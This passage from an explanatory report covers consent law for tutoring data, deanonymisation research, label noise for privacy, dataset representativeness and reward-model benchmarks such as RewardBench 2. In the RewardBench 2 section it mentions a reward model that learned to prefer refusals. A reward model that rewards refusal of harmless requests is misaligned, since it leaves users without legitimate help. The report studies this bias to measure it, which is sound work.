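FERPA has two relevant exceptions to its consent requirement. A school can share records with a contractor doing work that its own staff would otherwise do, as long as the school directly controls how the contractor uses the records. This can cover running a maths tutor for the school, but probably not training a reward model for the contractor's other customers. A school can also share records with researchers conducting a study on its behalf to improve teaching. A written agreement must set the study's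 purpose, scope and duration, and require the researchers to destroy identifiable data when they no longer need it.

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), online services generally need a parent's verifiable consent if they are aimed at children under 13 or know that they are collecting such children's data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Services now need separate consent to disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC says that disclosing data to train or develop AI is not integral. The rule also prohibits services from keeping children's data indefinitely.

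In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one of six bases, and people have to give it freely, for a specific purpose. Since pupils and parents may find it hard to refuse a school, state schools usually rely on their public task of providing education instead. A company that wants to train its own reward model on the records would need a separate legal basis. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion and some other sensitive subjects.

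| | FERPA | COPPA rule | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can consent | Parents, until the student turns 18 or enters higher education | Parents of children under 13 | For online services offered directly to children, the child from age 16, or a lower age of at least 13 set by the country; parents before that |
| What a school can authorise | Contractors under its direct control and studies on its behalf | Under FTC guidance, collection for the school's educational purposes only | Uses necessary for its public task |
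| Effect of the pupil's own agreement | None while the parent holds the right | None under 13 | Valid from the national age of consent for online services |

Suppose the pupil who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is 12, lives in the United States and uses a tutoring chatbot bought by the school. The school can let the company collect the conversation to provide the tutoring, but the company needs a parent's separate consent to send the conversation to another firm to train a reward model. If the pupil were 15, COPPA wouldn't apply, but any consent FERPA requires would still have to come from a parent. If the pupil had signed up for the chatbot at home, FERPA normally wouldn't apply.

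Developers should ask pupils as well, even when a parent's consent is legally enough, because a pupil may have told the tutor something their parents don't know. Ethics boards often require the child's own agreement, called assent, alongside a parent's permission. Pupils who refuse should still be able to use the tutor, since agreement given only to get help with homework isn't really voluntary.

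### What remains after removing names

Before releasing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses. They list ten languages that the software handled, but the dataset contains 68. *ShareChat* is stricter and drops conversations that are mostly in a language its privacy tools don't support, although researchers can still get links to the originals.

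Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a different detection tool on 5,000 of WildChat's English conversations after this clean-up and found apparent personal details in more than 70% of the users' queries. This figure overstates how many people were exposed, because many of the names belong to characters in stories and the tool sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. But when the researchers read the rarer kinds of match, such as email and home addresses, almost all were correct and many belonged to real people. One match was a genuine passport number. Nearly 15% of queries also touched on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that such tools aren't designed to detect.

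Removing every name from a conversation wouldn't make it anonymous, because a combination of ordinary facts can identify someone. Suppose a pupil in a year group of 200 mentions that they play in the school band, joined the school this term and have a twin. If 1 in 10 pupils are in the band, 1 in 20 are new and 1 in 50 have a twin, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of pupils who fit all three is 200 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 0.02. A classmate who knows of one such pupil can be almost certain who wrote the message.

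Language models with web search can make similar connections among strangers. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined redacted interviews that Anthropic had published about how people use AI at work. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published research, and Li matched six of these to specific publications. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) also identified people from the same interviews, as well as pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

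Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as a courtesy, not a privacy safeguard. However, in one part of the study, the interviewer told participants that their comments wouldn't be "personally attributed" to them, which a participant could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity.

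The risk of being identified varies greatly between people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) verified matches for 43 of 1,250 interviews (3.4%). They also created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, so that they could check every guess. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. Wen and Li then masked names and similar details in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had already identified, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. This shows that masking does little to protect people who are already easy to find, but the 85.3% figure does not apply to chatbot users in general.

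Someone can also link a person's conversations to each other without learning their name. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match later WildChat conversations to earlier ones by the same users, using only what the users wrote. They correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of users who had earlier chats, but also made a false match for 10% of users who had none. Rewriting the messages to hide personal details and writing style made very little difference to the matching. A match alone is therefore weak evidence, but linked conversations contain more clues to the person's identity than a single one.

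A model can also infer personal traits from what is left. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After they removed messages in which people described themselves, a language model could still often infer a user's country and gender. Place names may partly explain the result for country, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed them. The model also misidentified half of the women as men, so some people risk being exposed and others risk being given a false profile.

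Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. FERPA lets schools release de-identified records without consent, but besides deleting names, they have to consider whether other available information could identify a student. As identification becomes easier, a dataset that met these standards when researchers released it may no longer do so.

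### Adding noise to preference labels

Sometimes the sensitive part of a preference pair is the choice itself. An annotator who compares two answers about abortion, for example, may not want anyone to know which one they preferred. A technique called randomised response protects them by sometimes recording the opposite choice. The annotator's own device flips each label at random before sending it, so the developer never sees the true one. The probability of a flip is:

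p = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give more privacy. When ε is 1, the probability p that the device flips a label is 1 / (1 + 2.718), or 26.9%. An observer who initially thinks the two choices are equally likely can be only 73.1% sure of the annotator's true choice after seeing the recorded label. The annotator can always plausibly claim that the device flipped it.

Suppose a reward model agrees with 70% of the true labels. It will match a recorded label if it was right and the label stayed the same, or if it was wrong and the label flipped:

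recorded accuracy = 0.70 × 0.731 + 0.30 × 0.269 = 0.592

The model therefore appears to be only 59.2% accurate. But the evaluator knows p, and can reverse the calculation:

true accuracy = (recorded accuracy − p) / (1 − 2p) = (0.592 − 0.269) / 0.462 = 0.70

The correction recovers the right accuracy on average, but it magnifies random error. With 1,000 true labels, the standard error would be 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 flipped labels, it is √(0.592 × 0.408 / 1,000) / 0.462, or about 3.4 points. Matching the precision of true labels takes 5.4 times as many flipped labels.

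| ε | Labels flipped | Apparent accuracy when the true accuracy is 70% | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 54.9% | 19.7 times as many |
| 1 | 26.9% | 59.2% | 5.4 times as many |
| 2 | 11.9% | 65.2% | 1.9 times as many |
| 3 | 4.7% | 68.1% | 1.3 times as many |

Developers can make a similar correction in training. If a reward model gives the tutor's question a 69% chance of winning against the bare answer, 5/6, the chance that the recorded label favours the question is 0.269 + 0.462 × 0.69, or about 59%. Developers should compare this adjusted figure with the recorded labels during training. Without the adjustment, the model's predicted preferences would be closer to even than people's actual preferences.

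The protection weakens when one person labels many related pairs. If an annotator consistently prefers answers from one side of a political debate, about 73% of their recorded labels will still favour that side, and 50 labels are enough to reveal the pattern. Removing the codes that link an annotator's labels would help, but researchers need those codes to study disagreement.

Flipping labels also doesn't protect the text. Anyone with the dataset can still read the pupil's conversation about their twin and the school band, or an annotator's written comments. It wouldn't help much with WildReward's data either, because the label there comes from the user's next message. Changing "rejection" to "satisfaction" doesn't hide the user's reaction if the complaint is still in the file.

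### Who gets access

Since the text can still identify people, the main protection is to limit who can read it. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that chat logs need access controls and data minimisation as well as redaction. Its public files contain only code and combined results, with no transcripts or participant codes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, which aren't public either, so it repeats the analysis on WildChat to give other researchers something they can check.

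A reward-model developer could use a similar arrangement. Outside researchers would submit their model to the organisation that holds the data, which would run the test and return only the accuracy figures. The researchers couldn't inspect the pairs for bad labels, so the organisation should let a few independent reviewers check them under a confidentiality agreement.

Access limits also have to cover the companies that process the data. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a Stanford trial of a chatbot for personal reflection, in which the researchers scanned 17,930 messages for direct identifiers and found none. They still kept verbatim transcripts within the team and published only paraphrases. But to label the data, they sent the de-identified text to outside language models through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. OpenRouter's policy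 is not to store prompts, but the model providers could typically keep them for up to 30 days. A developer that uses a hosted judge model shares data in the same way and should disclose this in its consent form.

Users may also not expect people to read their chats. King and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI used people to review some chats, and that journalists found contractors for Meta who routinely saw identifying information. Google kept reviewed chats for three years by default, separately from the user's account. This partly hides the user's identity from reviewers, but it may also make the chats harder to find if the user later wants them deleted.

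### Withdrawal after training

People can withdraw their data only if the developer can find it. WildChat has no accounts, so a user would probably have to identify their own conversations. For annotators and pupils, a developer can store the list that links names to codes separately from the dataset. Destroying the list improves privacy but makes it much harder to withdraw later, so participants should know in advance when this will happen.

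Deleting a conversation from the dataset doesn't undo its effect on a trained reward model. The most reliable solution is to retrain the model without it. To reduce the computation this takes, a developer could divide the participants into ten groups, train a separate reward model on each group's data, and average the ten scores. When someone withdraws, the developer then has to retrain only one model. But each model learns from a tenth of the data, which may make the average less accurate than a single model trained on everything.

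Retraining the reward model doesn't change policies already trained on its scores. Such a policy may never have been trained on the conversation itself, and one preference pair among thousands probably had little effect on it, but removing that effect exactly would require retraining the policy too. Few developers would do this for a single request. They can instead promise to delete the text and exclude it from future training, and explain before people consent that existing models will stay in use.

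That promise may not always satisfy the law. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful, but people can often have their stored data erased, with some exceptions for research. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators have to consider whether someone could extract the data from it. In the United States, King and colleagues cite three cases in which the FTC required companies to delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it.

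Withdrawal from a test set is simpler. The evaluator deletes the person's pairs and recalculates each reward model's accuracy from the saved results for the rest. If 20 of 1,000 pairs are deleted and a model had judged 800 correctly, including 12 of the 20, its accuracy changes from 80.0% to 80.4% (788 of 980). Each version of the test set needs its own version number so that nobody mistakes this change for an improvement in the model. Copies that other people have already downloaded will still contain the deleted pairs.

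## Checking whose preferences the data represent

A reward model learns only from people who agree to share their data and don't withdraw it. An evaluator therefore has to find out who these people are and how closely they resemble the people who will use the system.

A system also affects people who never use it, so their preferences matter too. Adults on a crowd-work website might label the data for a maths tutor, but pupils will use the tutor and their teachers will have to deal with the results. In the WildChat request for a recommendation letter, the reply probably mattered most to the student, who would be left out even if the data perfectly represented WildChat's users.

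### Where people drop out

People can drop out of a dataset at five stages. The table shows these stages for WildReward's training data, using some of the filters that Peng and colleagues list in an appendix.

| Stage | Who drops out |
|---|---|
| Access | People who never come across WildChat's website |
| Taking part | People who are happy with the chatbot they already have |
| Consent | Visitors who reject the terms |
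| Giving feedback | Users who leave, or whose next message contains no clear opinion |
| Filtering | Users who write in languages other than English and Chinese, send requests of fewer than five words, or get replies of fewer than ten words |

The filter for short replies would remove the bare answer, 5/6, along with any sign that the user liked it.

Small differences in how many people each stage of data collection keeps from each group compound. Suppose a population of 10,000 contains 4,000 people in group A and 6,000 in group B, and each stage keeps 90% of group A but only 70% of group B. After five stages, about 2,360 people from group A and 1,010 from group B remain, so group A makes up 40% of the population but 70% of the data. This skew isn't visible in the finished dataset, so developers should count how many people remain after each stage, by group if possible.

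### Who produced the main datasets

WildChat's visitors didn't fill in a survey, so researchers know little about them beyond what they wrote. Researchers also know little about the voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request, read replies from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site identifies voters only by their network address. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024.

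Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe the communities behind WildChat and Arena as narrow, with many requests about coding and similar tasks. For PRISM, they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific and asked them about their backgrounds, values and experience with AI before they talked to 21 language models. The British and American samples roughly match each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers ran 33 separate national studies with quotas so that a few countries would not dominate.

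Community Alignment is a larger dataset from Meta, with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset and a separate survey of 15,000 people, which used nationally representative samples from the same countries. The dataset's annotators are not nationally representative. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but this is a weaker standard than national representativeness because it ignores education and region.

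| Dataset | People | Size | Language | Background information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Visitors to a free website | About 186,000 cases after WildReward's filters | 68 languages, two of them in WildReward | No survey |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | About 90,000 | About 240,000 votes | 77% English, 5% Chinese | No survey |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations | Almost all English | Detailed survey |
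| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | 66% of comparisons not in English | Age, gender, ethnicity and country |

Even PRISM's participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English. Kirk and colleagues also told the language models in PRISM to write no more than 50 words, so that length wouldn't influence the ratings. As a result, researchers can't use the data to learn whether some groups want more detail than others.

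A large set of comparisons can come from a small number of people. An early public dataset from Anthropic contains 169,352 comparisons, made by 115 annotators according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues, or 143 according to Chiang and colleagues. By either count, the average annotator supplied more than 1,000 comparisons.

### How much groups differ

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, which varied somewhat between groups. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

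Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 language models by how often each got a higher rating than the others. Some models moved several places depending on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. But chance may explain much of these shifts. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, the order of the top ten models varied widely from sample to sample.

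In another, more informative experiment, they repeatedly drew a panel of participants, picked the language model that the panel rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited other people. In the United States, panels of 100 men picked models that suited the population less well than representative panels of the same size did. Panels of 100 white people picked models that suited the population better on average than representative panels did, so a developer who looked only at that average would have chosen an all-white panel, even though its picks suited people who were not white less well.

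No language model was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one among Americans had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if participants picked at random.

In the survey of values by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, participants chose between four responses to everyday requests. The researchers had edited three of the responses so that one favoured a particular value, one favoured its opposite, and one favoured neither. The fourth was a Llama model's default reply. Most of the requests concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey: religious tradition versus secular reasoning, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, and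 their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

The 41% is a rough figure. Each participant saw only about 14 requests on these two dimensions, so two people with the same values could easily get different scores. The main analysis also leaves out every case where someone chose Llama's default reply, which may make people seem less satisfied with existing models than they are.

### Which responses Arena's voters see

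Arena's votes depend on which language models the site shows, as well as on who votes. Chiang and colleagues showed evenly matched pairs more often, because it takes more votes to tell which model is better. They corrected for this by weighting each vote by 1 divided by the probability of showing that pair, the same method as for comment rates. On average, this removes the effect of sampling models unevenly, but it does not correct for who votes.

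*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises other aspects of the sampling. It reports that Arena showed models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta much more often than other developers' models, and that companies with proprietary models received 61.4% of the data. These companies could use the data to train for the tastes of Arena's voters. In the paper's experiment, raising the share of Arena data in training from 0% to 70% raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

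The paper also found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result. One company tested 27 versions. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

The site's operators reply that any developer could test several versions if there was capacity, and that their rules had been public since March 2024. They estimate that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. They also point out that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model, so the training experiment doesn't show what would happen with Arena's human voters. They confirm that they show the best models more often and say this improves the experience for visitors.

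Simon Willison, a software developer, complained that an earlier reply on Twitter did not address the incentive to test dozens of versions and publish the best one. The longer reply addresses it with the estimate of 11 points and a promise to mark some scores as provisional. If more than ten versions were tested in parallel, the published score will stay provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes.

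New votes can correct a leaderboard score, but the preference pairs remain unevenly sampled. A reward model trained on Arena's votes learns from many comparisons between strong models from large companies and fewer that involve unusual responses.

### Reweighting the labels

A developer who knows which group each label comes from can correct for unequal group sizes. Suppose group A supplies 70% of the labels and prefers the short answer 65% of the time, while group B supplies 30% and prefers it 40% of the time. Overall, the short answer wins 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 40% = 57.5% of the comparisons.

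If the system's users are 40% group A and 60% group B, the figure should be 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%. To get this result from the existing labels, the developer gives each label a weight:

weight = group's share of the users / group's share of the labels

A label from group A gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57, and one from group B gets 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. In training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each preference pair by its weight. In testing, each pair counts towards accuracy in proportion to its weight. A reward model that always prefers the short answer would be 57.5% accurate without the weights and 50% accurate with them, which is no better than guessing.

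As with the weights for comment rates, the correction makes the result less precise. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For 1,000 labels, this is 1,000² / (700 × 0.57² + 300 × 2²), or about 700. Losing the equivalent of 300 labels raises the standard error from about 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, a small increase compared with the 7.5-point error that weighting removes. But if group B supplied only 3% of the labels, each of its labels would need a weight of 20, and the 1,000 labels would be equivalent to about 82 equally weighted ones.

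The developer also has to decide whom the weighted data should represent. Weighting to match current users excludes people who stopped using the system because it served them badly, and people who are affected by it but don't use it.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting only changes how much the existing labels count, so it cannot add the views of Hindi speakers to WildReward, which has no Hindi conversations. A developer can weight WildChat and Arena by language but not by age or education, because the data don't include those details.

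Weighting also assumes that participants are similar to others in their group. PRISM's participants are all English-speaking crowd workers, so giving more weight to those from one country makes the data better represent that country's English-speaking crowd workers, but not necessarily its other residents.

A harder problem is that people can't choose a response they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every response shown is secular, the religious users' labels record only which secular response they disliked least.

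The researchers tested how much this matters by using PRISM's prompts and replacing the annotators with a judge model that always chose the response closest to a particular value, such as tradition. Even with such consistent labels, policies trained on PRISM's original responses barely moved towards the chosen value. The researchers then prompted a single language model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. Policies fine-tuned on these responses beat the untrained versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, compared with roughly half for policies trained on the original responses.

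These percentages show that the range of responses limited what training could achieve, but they don't measure how much people would like the new policies, because the same judge chose the training labels and scored the results. Ordinary sampling produced at least one traditional response in only 15% of sets of four, averaged across language models, and the new method raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses the new method for three of the four responses at the start of each conversation.

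People's standards can also change after a developer collects the data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of language models that had not changed. In 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, the share of votes that rated both responses as bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

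The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, which suggests that individual people became harder to please. Several people can share an address and one person can use several, which weakens this evidence. Harder prompts could also explain some of the rise, although it persisted when the researchers controlled for prompt difficulty and language.

People's choices between two responses were stable, which is fairly reassuring for reward models trained on preference pairs. Changing standards matter more for WildReward and other models trained on whether users were satisfied with a single response, because a complaint from 2024 may reflect a higher standard than one from 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest having people judge some of the same responses in every period to measure this change. When they estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the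 average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

### Ten times as many users

Peng and colleagues tested whether a reward model improves when its training data come from more people. They built pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and trained a version of WildReward on each. At every size they tried, the version trained on data from more users scored higher on the normal part of RM-Bench.

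They attribute this to the diversity of the users, but it could have a simpler cause. One person's messages tend to resemble each other, so 100 messages from one user contain less information than one message from each of 100 users. The formula used earlier for pupils in the same class shows how large the effect can be. Suppose differences between users account for 5% of the variation in 10,000 labels. If 1,000 users supply ten labels each, the data are equivalent to 10,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.05), or about 6,900 independent labels. If 100 users supply 100 labels each, the data are equivalent to 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 1,700.

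More users also bring more varied requests, which would help a reward model even if everyone had the same taste. RM-Bench mostly tests whether a reward model recognises correct and safe responses. A higher score on it doesn't show that the model represents more people's preferences.

Community Alignment would allow a better test, because at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts. Researchers could train one reward model on labels from a narrow group and another on labels from a broad one, keeping the prompts, responses and number of annotators the same. They could then compare how accurately the two models predict the preferences of people who supplied no training labels.

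### Testing whether reward models adapt

If people want different responses, a good reward model should change its ranking to suit the user. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as formality, length or technical detail. For each response, a language model wrote a request that makes that response the best of the four. In one set, the responses define armed robbery. The short, formal one is best for a user who wants a precise legal definition, and the chatty one is best for a user preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

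A reward model that ignored these differences and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best of the four 25% of the time. The best results among 24 reward models were 69.97% and 49.27%, respectively. Reward models can evidently adapt to what a user asks for, but even the best chose the wrong response about half the time.

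RMGAP doesn't test whose preferences a reward model has learned. Language models wrote the responses and the requests, and each request makes the preference fairly clear. A reward model could score well by matching responses to the request, without having learned anything about how teenagers and lawyers differ.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered the list and another that avoided it. It also had the highest accuracy of the models tested, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject.

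However, the main test doesn't give the reward models any information about the user, so they can't account for what that user wants. They do better than chance partly because the chosen responses are better in general. Human raters scored the chosen responses between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. When the researchers added the user's past questions, accuracy usually fell. Given the list of what the user wanted, Gemini-3-Flash got at least 97.8% right, so the difficult part is working out what someone wants from their history.

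Ma and colleagues also claim that the test predicts which reward models will work best in practice. They compared its ranking with one based on best-of-16 sampling and another based on reinforcement learning. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning.

These correlations come from only six reward models, all scalar. If the rankings were unrelated, six models would still produce a correlation at least this high about a third of the time for sampling and a quarter of the time for reinforcement learning. The researchers defend the rankings on the grounds that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs, but this doesn't make up for having so few models. The least accurate of the six came second in both practical tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9,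 so a single model can change the conclusion.

### One reward model or several

A developer could train one reward model for everyone, one for each group, or one for each person. The case for sharing a model is strongest where people want the same thing. PRISM's participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings for whether a language model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied much more widely.

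A shared reward model also has more data to learn from. In the reweighting example, the short answer wins half the comparisons overall but only 40% in group B, so a shared estimate is wrong by 10 percentage points for that group. An estimate from group B's labels alone avoids this error but is noisier. With n labels, its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), which is 10 points for 24 labels and 2.8 points for 300. With fewer than about 24 labels on a type of question, the shared estimate is more accurate for group B.

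There is usually too little data from any one person to establish their individual preferences. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, spread over many subjects. Asking people in advance what they want doesn't fully solve this, because PRISM's participants often judged responses by different qualities from those they had called important in an earlier survey.

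Groups provide more data than individuals, but people within them disagree too. In the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, opinions varied widely within every country, so a separate reward model for Brazil would still mispredict the preferences of many Brazilians. It would also assign them preferences based on where they live, when some might rather state their own.

The current evidence favours a shared reward model that takes account of what users ask for, with its accuracy published separately for each group. If accuracy for one group is much lower than disagreement within that group can explain, the developer should collect more labels from the group and consider a separate model. Developers should be more cautious with personal reward models, especially in teaching, where a pupil's votes are a poor guide to learning.

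## Building test comparisons that isolate quality

A reward model can score high accuracy on test pairs without recognising quality, because two responses rarely differ in just one respect. Suppose a developer tests a tutoring reward model on pairs in which an expert asks the pupil a question and a novice gives the answer. The expert's replies are also longer and end in a question mark. A reward model that favoured question marks would get every pair right, and the developer might conclude that it recognises good teaching.

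A feature that varies along with quality in this way is a confound. Length is the best-known example. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) paired stories from Reddit and found that the preferred story was the longer one in about 65% of pairs, so a program that always picked the longer story would have been about 65% accurate.

Length can also count against a response. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which supplied two of the tests for WildReward. Its results include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name suggests, chooses by length. On pairs of correct and incorrect computer programs, it was right 31% of the time. Reversing its choices would give about 69%, better than all but one of the 15 reward models and judge set-ups in the same comparison. Such baselines take almost no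 compute, so every test set should come with a few.

### Ways to remove confounds

**Fresh prompts.** A reward model that has seen the test prompts in training may recognise the preferred response instead of judging it. Malik and colleagues note that most earlier tests reuse prompts from public benchmarks. About 70% of the prompts in their own test, RewardBench 2, are unreleased messages from WildChat users, and they checked for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 and the original RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained, which hints that the other developers had tuned their models to the original test. Prompts stop being fresh once researchers publish them, but Frick and colleagues can replace theirs because they use votes from Chatbot Arena, which keeps collecting new prompts and votes.

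**Matched length.** A developer can drop pairs with a large difference in length, but this doesn't help if the chosen response in the remaining pairs is usually a little longer. Fein and colleagues balanced the differences instead, sorting their pairs into 100 bands by difference in length and removing pairs until the chosen story was shorter as often as it was longer, by similar amounts. However, some responses are better because they contain more detail, and a balanced test can't show whether a reward model gives the right amount of credit for it.

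**Screening for errors.** If one of two poems is in the wrong language, the pair tests whether a reward model detects that error. To test for style, the developer has to remove faulty responses before anyone compares them.

**Deliberate defects.** A developer can test how a reward model handles errors by adding them to answers, as Malik and colleagues did with false facts, but Frick and colleagues object that artificial errors look different from natural ones. A reward model might learn to spot signs that a language model was told to make a mistake. For part of PPE, Frick and colleagues had four language models answer each prompt 32 times, then paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model. The paired answers contain natural errors and are similar in style, but sorting them into correct and incorrect requires an answer key.

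When each prompt has three rejected responses, as in most of RewardBench 2, a confound can lead a reward model to the correct choice on its own only if it favours the chosen response over all three. The extra rejected responses help less if they share the same fault.

This format also makes scores look worse. Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response above each of three rejected ones 90% of the time. It ranks the chosen response first on 90% of prompts if its mistakes all fall on the same prompts, but on only 70% if they all fall on different ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and the change of format could explain much of the difference.

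### RewardBench 2

To build RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues selected about 3,000 prompts, then cut them to 1,865 by hand. They divided these into six domains and collected responses from 20 language models, along with some written by people.

| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the rejected responses | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | False statements | Two language models agree |
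| Precise instructions | 160 | Break a rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checks the rule |
| Maths | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote among responses, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Comply when they shouldn't | Written criteria applied by GPT-4o, then a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answer a slightly different question | The way the response was produced |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer to a question with several right ones | A check by hand |

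Outside the safety domain, which leaves 1,415 of the prompts (76%), each label depends on something a reader could check, such as a fact, a sum or a missing letter. But Malik and colleagues did not check all of these labels themselves. For factuality and focus, just over half of the test, they looked at samples or at the procedure.

The safety labels depend on what a language model ought to do, and they are also confounded with refusal. As Malik and colleagues describe the domain, each prompt has three responses that comply and one that doesn't, and the noncompliant response is always the chosen one. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. WildReward developed a similar bias. Adding harmless requests, for which the helpful response is the right one, would expose such a model.

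The ties domain is the most relevant to tasks without an answer key, because it tests how a reward model scores equally good responses. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.9. It passes, because both right answers beat the wrong one and the gap of 0.7 between right and wrong is larger than the gap of 0.4 between the right answers. If "red" scored 3.0, the order would still be correct, but the gap between the right answers would be 1.4. Training on those scores would push a policy towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown". A tutoring test could use the same method, with several equally useful questions and a few bad replies.

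The best reward model in the paper, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, averaged 84.1%. It scored 66.3% on precise instructions and 98.4% on focus, so the focus domain has little room left to separate good reward models from very good ones. The average weights each domain equally, so one ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one focus prompt.

### WritingPreferenceBench

A reward model could do well on RewardBench 2 without being able to tell a dull story from a good one. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, try to test this ability on its own. Their test set, WritingPreferenceBench, first appeared in October 2025. It has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres that range from poetry to advertising. They built it in five steps:

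1. Two creative-writing teachers outlined tasks in 51 categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, which both teachers reviewed. One asks for a poem about a broken refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen.
2. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt.
3. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.
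4. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored responses from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative enough to publish).
5. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair had no obvious confound, such as a large difference in length.

The four scalar models averaged 52.7% across both languages, close to guessing, and 14 judge models averaged 53.9%. The abstract reports 81.8% for generative reward models and suggests that judging creative writing may require written reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of each reward model.

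| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
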